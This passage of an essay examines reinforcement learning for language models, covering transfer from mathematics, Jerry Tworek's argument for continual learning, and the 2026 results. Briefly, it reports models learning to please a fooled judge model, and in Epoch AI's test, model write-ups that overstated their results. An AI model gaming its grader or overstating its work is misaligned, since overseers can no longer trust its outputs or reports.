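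Instead of waiting for a slow outcome, a lab can also get a quick judgment from a second model, for example by having it grade each chapter of a book. The Transcript Desk's interview shows that OpenAI relies heavily on this idea, since Dubois considers models that judge other models critical for both training and evaluation. The risk is that the judge can be fooled, like the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained. A model trained this way learns to write what the judge approves of, and the resulting book may not be good.

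Dubois expects RL to work in law, medicine and finance too, and sees nothing about mathematics or code that would confine it to them. The obstacles he describes are practical. The programmers who build the models notice at once when a model writes bad code, but they cannot tell what is wrong with its legal work. Results are also easier to check in some fields than in others. Models have improved quickly at cybersecurity because a developer can immediately test whether a reported vulnerability is real. Each new field still needs suitable data and experts who care about the result, and because there are few such people, OpenAI has to choose which fields to do first.

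### Whether skill transfers

On the Sequoia podcast, the host asked the olympiad team whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Wei answered by describing the method, saying that the team had focused on general techniques for improving RL and was excited to use them in other fields. Brown added that OpenAI still had to incorporate the work into its other models, so the company did not yet have results to report on transfer to other fields.

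Researchers who have trained such models disagree about how much transfer to expect. Ashvin Nair worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI before moving to Cursor, which makes a programming tool. According to the notes to Latent Space's *State of RL/Reasoning: IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, he thinks RL does not generalize beyond the training distribution, the range of tasks that the model practises on. He proposes bringing economically useful tasks into that range by designing the product and the model together. He also recalls that in 2022 he would have taken a gold medal in the informatics olympiad as a sign that AI was solved, but when AI achieved this, life went on as before.

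Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, takes nearly the opposite view. According to the episode description in Metacast's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning* (2026), he explains why training on narrow domains like mathematics and code "generalizes surprisingly well". Both men have seen unpublished results, but neither the notes nor the description includes any measurements. The phrase "beyond the training distribution" is also vague, since it can mean anything from a new programming language to a new profession.

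A proper test would train a model on mathematics alone and then measure its performance on other tasks. Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most models that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other fields. They then trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics only. The versions trained with RL also did well in other areas, while those finetuned on written solutions often lost general abilities.

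This is better evidence for transfer than any of the contests, because the researchers controlled what the model practised. It also suggests why the published models looked so poor, since many developers had relied on finetuning. But the other areas, such as coding, science questions and planning, were tested on benchmarks with clear tasks and scores. We cannot tell from good results there whether practice in mathematics helps a model advise a client who has not worked out what to ask.

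Dubois offers a way to reconcile Nair and Vinyals. He thinks the algorithm generalizes well, but whether a trained model generalizes from one task to another depends on whether both need the same underlying skill. A model that is good at mathematics competitions will probably be good at coding competitions, because both supply everything it needs in a few lines of text. A consultant or a financial analyst first has to find out what the problem is and where the relevant information might be. Competition problems give a model little practice at that, so he thinks it is a mistake to assume that a model that wins competitions can do almost anything.

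What a model learns in training can even make it perform worse in other situations. Dubois gives the example of a user who asks a model to change a file but mistypes its name. A model that has learned to follow explicit instructions very closely may edit the wrong file, whereas a person would have noticed the mistake.

The Decoder's article on the exchange with Marcus contrasted fast progress in mathematics, coding and structured games with stalled progress in creative work, strategy and reasoning that depends heavily on context, though it gave no measurements for the second group. If skill transferred freely, progress in the verifiable domains should have improved the others too. A gap of this kind is evidence against free transfer, but not against Tworek's criterion, which predicts faster progress wherever rewards are easier to obtain.

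## 2026: why Tworek came to think scaled RL was not enough

On 5 January 2026, Tworek announced that he was leaving OpenAI after nearly seven years. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* reports that he told his team he wanted "to try and explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". In an interview recorded a few days later, he said that the company had become more conservative and that high-risk work had become difficult there. He thought the same of the other large AI companies, according to the show's description, Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). Companies compete to have the best model at any moment, their organisation charts limit what each team may study, and researchers on very high salaries don't want to risk their jobs on research that is unlikely to succeed.

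Wired's unnamed sources gave a more specific cause. They said OpenAI had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute with Tworek over research direction, according to the summary in Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*. According to a Financial Times report, republished in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning during use and its parameters change with experience. People close to him said OpenAI's leadership refused his requests for more staff and computing power. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with his scientific approach and thought the existing architecture of large language models was more promising.

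Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the newspaper's wider claim that the company was neglecting long-term research, and said such research still used most of its computing power. That could be true even if OpenAI turned Tworek down, since long-term research on language models would count too. If the reports are right, Tworek and Pachocki disagreed about the science as well as about how much risk to take. Pachocki presumably had access to much the same unpublished results and came to the opposite conclusion, so Tworek's departure is not in itself a sign that the reasoning models had reached a limit.

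### The revised argument

Tworek explained his new position that January on two podcasts, Core Memory and Unsupervised Learning. He began with what works. According to Stellar Moments, he sees practically no limit to how far pretraining and RL can improve a model at whatever a lab trains it to do, and he considers the gains from scaling predictable.

He was less confident about tasks unlike those in training, where he thought models probably did not perform that well. The experiments on transfer from mathematics had more mixed results. He leaned towards thinking that the field needs something new, rather than that RL is still young and will generalize better with scale. His reason was partly efficiency. Labs look for what their last model did badly, collect data aimed at those weaknesses and train the next model on it. This produces a better model every few months, but it is slow, and he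 wanted a method that learns more from less data.

Tworek's main objection was that current models had no good way to revise what they know after failing, although a user could paste in the error message or rephrase the request. "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*.

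Taken literally, this is too strong. A reasoning model often detects a mistake in its chain of thought and tries something else, and Tworek himself had praised o3 for continuing to search. But the correction exists only in the model's context window, the text it can process at one time. The model's parameters don't change, so it is just as likely to make the same mistake in the next session, unless some software has saved a note and adds it to the new context.

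A calculation shows how much learning from failure could be worth. (The numbers are only an illustration.) Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If nothing carries over between attempts, it needs about 6,900 of them for an even chance of success, because

n ≈ ln 2 / p = 0.693 / 0.0001.

If each failure instead raises the chance of success on the next attempt by 1% of its current value, from 0.0001 to 0.000101 and so on, the model needs only about 430 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. Codex in 2021 did not learn from its failed attempts, which is why a hundred attempts did so little for the hardest problems. Notes in the context window can provide some of the same benefit, depending on how much a model can learn from them and how long that learning lasts.

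Tworek concluded that continual learning is necessary for AGI. He said he would not use the term "unless we get models that can work themselves through difficulties and get unstuck". This is partly a matter of definition, and he accepted that by some definitions a model that solves olympiad problems and proves new theorems might already qualify. But evidence can settle whether models with fixed parameters get stuck where a person would eventually find a way through.

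Tworek thought continual learning was difficult because training is a "fundamentally fragile process". Engineers have to work hard to keep a training run stable, or the model can be ruined. People take in new information all the time and very rarely become incoherent as a result. During ordinary training, a lab can watch for trouble and go back to an earlier saved copy, but a model that learned from every user would need to stay stable without that supervision. Tworek suspected that research on the problem has to happen at large scale, which only a few labs can afford, and those labs were busy with RL.

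### What changed, and the date for AGI

In January 2026, Tworek said that AGI required continual learning and multimodal perception (the ability to take in images, sound and other inputs besides text) as well as scaled RL. About a year and a half earlier, he had been certain that scaling RL as far as possible would lead to AGI, according to Stellar Moments' *Why One of OpenAI's Top Researchers Walked Away* (2026). In his October 2025 interview on The MAD Podcast, he already expected future systems to need further components, so his view probably changed gradually.

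He still wanted to combine RL with strong pretraining, and he hoped to see RL succeed on an even better model of the world. The Decoder reports that he thought AGI was likely by 2029. The Stellar Moments summary gives a range of 2026 to 2029, but it also describes him criticising people who expect AGI within two years, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts in the year of the interview. "By 2029" is therefore the safer version, and it implies that he expected somebody to solve continual learning within about three years.

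### Does continual learning need a new method?

Researchers have known of this difficulty, called catastrophic forgetting, for more than 35 years. A neural network stores what it has learned across all its parameters, so adjusting them for something new can damage earlier learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes several ways companies work around this. They can mix old data with the new during further training. They can give the model a database to search, or a longer context window (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens). They can also leave the model as it is and train a small addition, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

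LoRA replaces a table of parameters W with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B can be 4,096 by 8 and A 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training therefore takes few computing resources and leaves the original W intact. LoRA works well for small adjustments, but it cannot make large changes to what a model can do.

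Nathan Lambert thinks that workarounds and scale will be enough. He calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that researchers find irresistible whether or not it matters, and expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from people who learn on the job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models could transform the world without continual learning. Tworek disagrees with Lambert but could agree with Mowshowitz, since a technology can have enormous effects without being AGI.

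Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", though he did not describe the evidence in the remark that Transformer quotes. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both treat continual learning as worth solving, but expect it to be a smaller obstacle than Tworek does.

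Dwarkesh Patel doubts scaled RL more than Tworek does. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. That December, in an essay transcribed in Web Directions' *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he said he was confused by people who expect AGI very soon but are also enthusiastic about scaling RL. If a human-like learner were close, he argued, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed", because such a learner could learn each skill on the job. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a lab can reasonably train its models on spreadsheets this year even if it hopes next year's models will teach themselves, especially if it isn't sure of the date. Patel also thinks continual learning may arrive in stages, as learning from examples in the context window did after GPT-3. If so, RL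 would not become obsolete all at once.

The strongest support for Tworek comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and his former student Khurram Javed, who have founded the company Oak Lab. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is vastly more complicated than any system that operates in it. A model can therefore hold only a rough approximation of the world, which it has to keep adjusting to whichever part it is in. Their reason for continual learning is different from Tworek's. Even a model that never got stuck would need to learn the habits of a particular company or the wear in a particular robot's motors, because no training set could have included them.

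Like Tworek, they have no objection to pretraining. Javed said their one big disagreement with current practice is that a model stops learning once people start using it. He gave the programming tool Cursor as a partial exception, because it updates its autocomplete model using data from many users at once. Training on such a large batch protects the model from forgetting, but it also means that one user cannot teach it anything specific. Updating the whole model after each example would badly damage its earlier knowledge.

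Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable". Training normally changes each parameter wᵢ by the rule

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ × ∂L/∂wᵢ,

where L is the error and αᵢ is the step size, which controls how far the parameter moves. In his proposal every parameter has its own step size, and the system learns these step sizes too. Take a toy network with two parameters, both equal to 1. An old skill needs the first to stay at 1, and a new example needs the two to add up to 3. With equal step sizes, training on the new example moves both parameters to 1.5, which damages the old skill. If the first parameter's step size is a hundredth of the second's, they end up at about 1.01 and 1.99, and the old skill is nearly untouched. The hard part is finding out which parameters to protect in a network with billions of them.

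Sutton's second ingredient is a supply of fresh units. An ordinary network starts with random parameters, and training gradually uses up that variety. Continual backprop, an algorithm that Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*, keeps adding new units with random parameters, and further training determines which are useful. Javed does not think anyone can simply apply these methods to an existing language model. He would train a new foundation model from scratch, because the system has to learn how to learn from the beginning. Sutton hopes to put the pieces together over the next couple of years, so "curable" describes a research plan that has not yet been demonstrated at the scale of today's models.

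Google has tried changing the architecture instead. In its Nested Learning method, published in November 2025, some layers update quickly and others slowly, so that new information does not immediately overwrite old. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks did not test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". He said a system that learned as people do would also have to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

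A solution would also create a safety problem. Companies test a model's safety before release and assume the model will stay the same afterwards. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that if a model keeps learning, those tests may no longer be valid.

### Core Automation

Tworek started a new company, Core Automation, to act on this argument. It aims to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and RL, and architectures that scale better than the transformer, the design behind current large language models, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. One of his complaints about the transformer, according to the Stellar Moments summary of his Core Memory interview, is that it performs a fixed number of steps for each token, however hard the problem. Reasoning models, which he helped create, get around this by writing more tokens,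 and he now wants to replace that workaround.

The company also wants to become "the most automated AI lab in the world", beginning with its own research. Small teams would use AI agents to do work that once took whole organisations. This plan is compatible with Tworek's diagnosis, even though the agents would be the same models that he says cannot learn from failure. Many machine-learning experiments quickly produce a measurable result, so existing methods suit them, and people can step in when the agents get stuck.

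Investors have funded the attempt. Sacra's company profile, *Core Automation*, reports a first round of $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, with Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel reportedly taking part. In May 2026 the company was in early talks to raise another $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion. Axios reports that it filed in August to raise up to $500 million, and describes it as a developer of continual learning models that has hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These reports are evidence of confidence in Tworek, but they describe no working method and so don't show progress on the problem.

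Tworek spoke about automated research at a developer event in mid-2026. According to *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, an account by the event's host, AGI House, his main point was that agents can now write code, run experiments and generate more ideas than people can inspect, so the bottleneck moves from producing work to checking it. He said that "the era of evals is done", meaning that fixed tests are no longer very informative, and that a better test is whether a system keeps improving in real use.

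The same problem limited Codex in 2021, and it also affects continual learning. A model that updates itself from experience needs feedback on whether it did well, and workplaces give slower and noisier feedback than software tests do. If the feedback is wrong, the model will learn the wrong thing and retain it.

### How the evidence of 2026 bears on the diagnosis

In mathematics, existing methods went much further in 2026 than Tworek's January interviews might have suggested. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the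 best models. In November, a proof was found with AI for the Riemann hypothesis, a statement connected with the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

The FrontierMath result fits the first step of Tworek's argument very well. A program can check the answers, labs train heavily on mathematics, and he expected practically unlimited improvement under those conditions. The result is therefore weak evidence about what models can do in areas where they have had little training.

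The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for him. The training data could not have contained it, and generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. Unless the system changed its parameters during the work, the proof shows that a model with fixed parameters can overcome extraordinary difficulties, at least when it can check its steps and keep a record of what has failed. Lambert would expect that. But proofs have unusually clear standards of correctness, and a single success does not show how often such systems get stuck elsewhere. It also doesn't address Sutton's argument, which is about adapting to circumstances that no training set contains.

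Testing models on AI research comes closer to what Core Automation hopes to do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which supports Tworek's point about checking.

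The models could run experiments and see the outcomes, but they still fell far short. That looks like the failure Tworek described, though fixed parameters may not be the cause. The models might have chosen poor experiments or needed a larger budget. The standard was also demanding, because it was a method that one human team had found but most researchers given the same problem might not have. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but did not fully solve the task, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

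Researchers could test Tworek's diagnosis directly by giving a model the same research problem and computing budget under two conditions. In the first, the model could only keep notes on its failed experiments, while in the second it could also update its parameters from them. If the second version did clearly better without losing its other abilities, that would be strong evidence for Tworek's view that continual learning was what was missing. If notes alone worked just as well, Lambert's view would look more likely.
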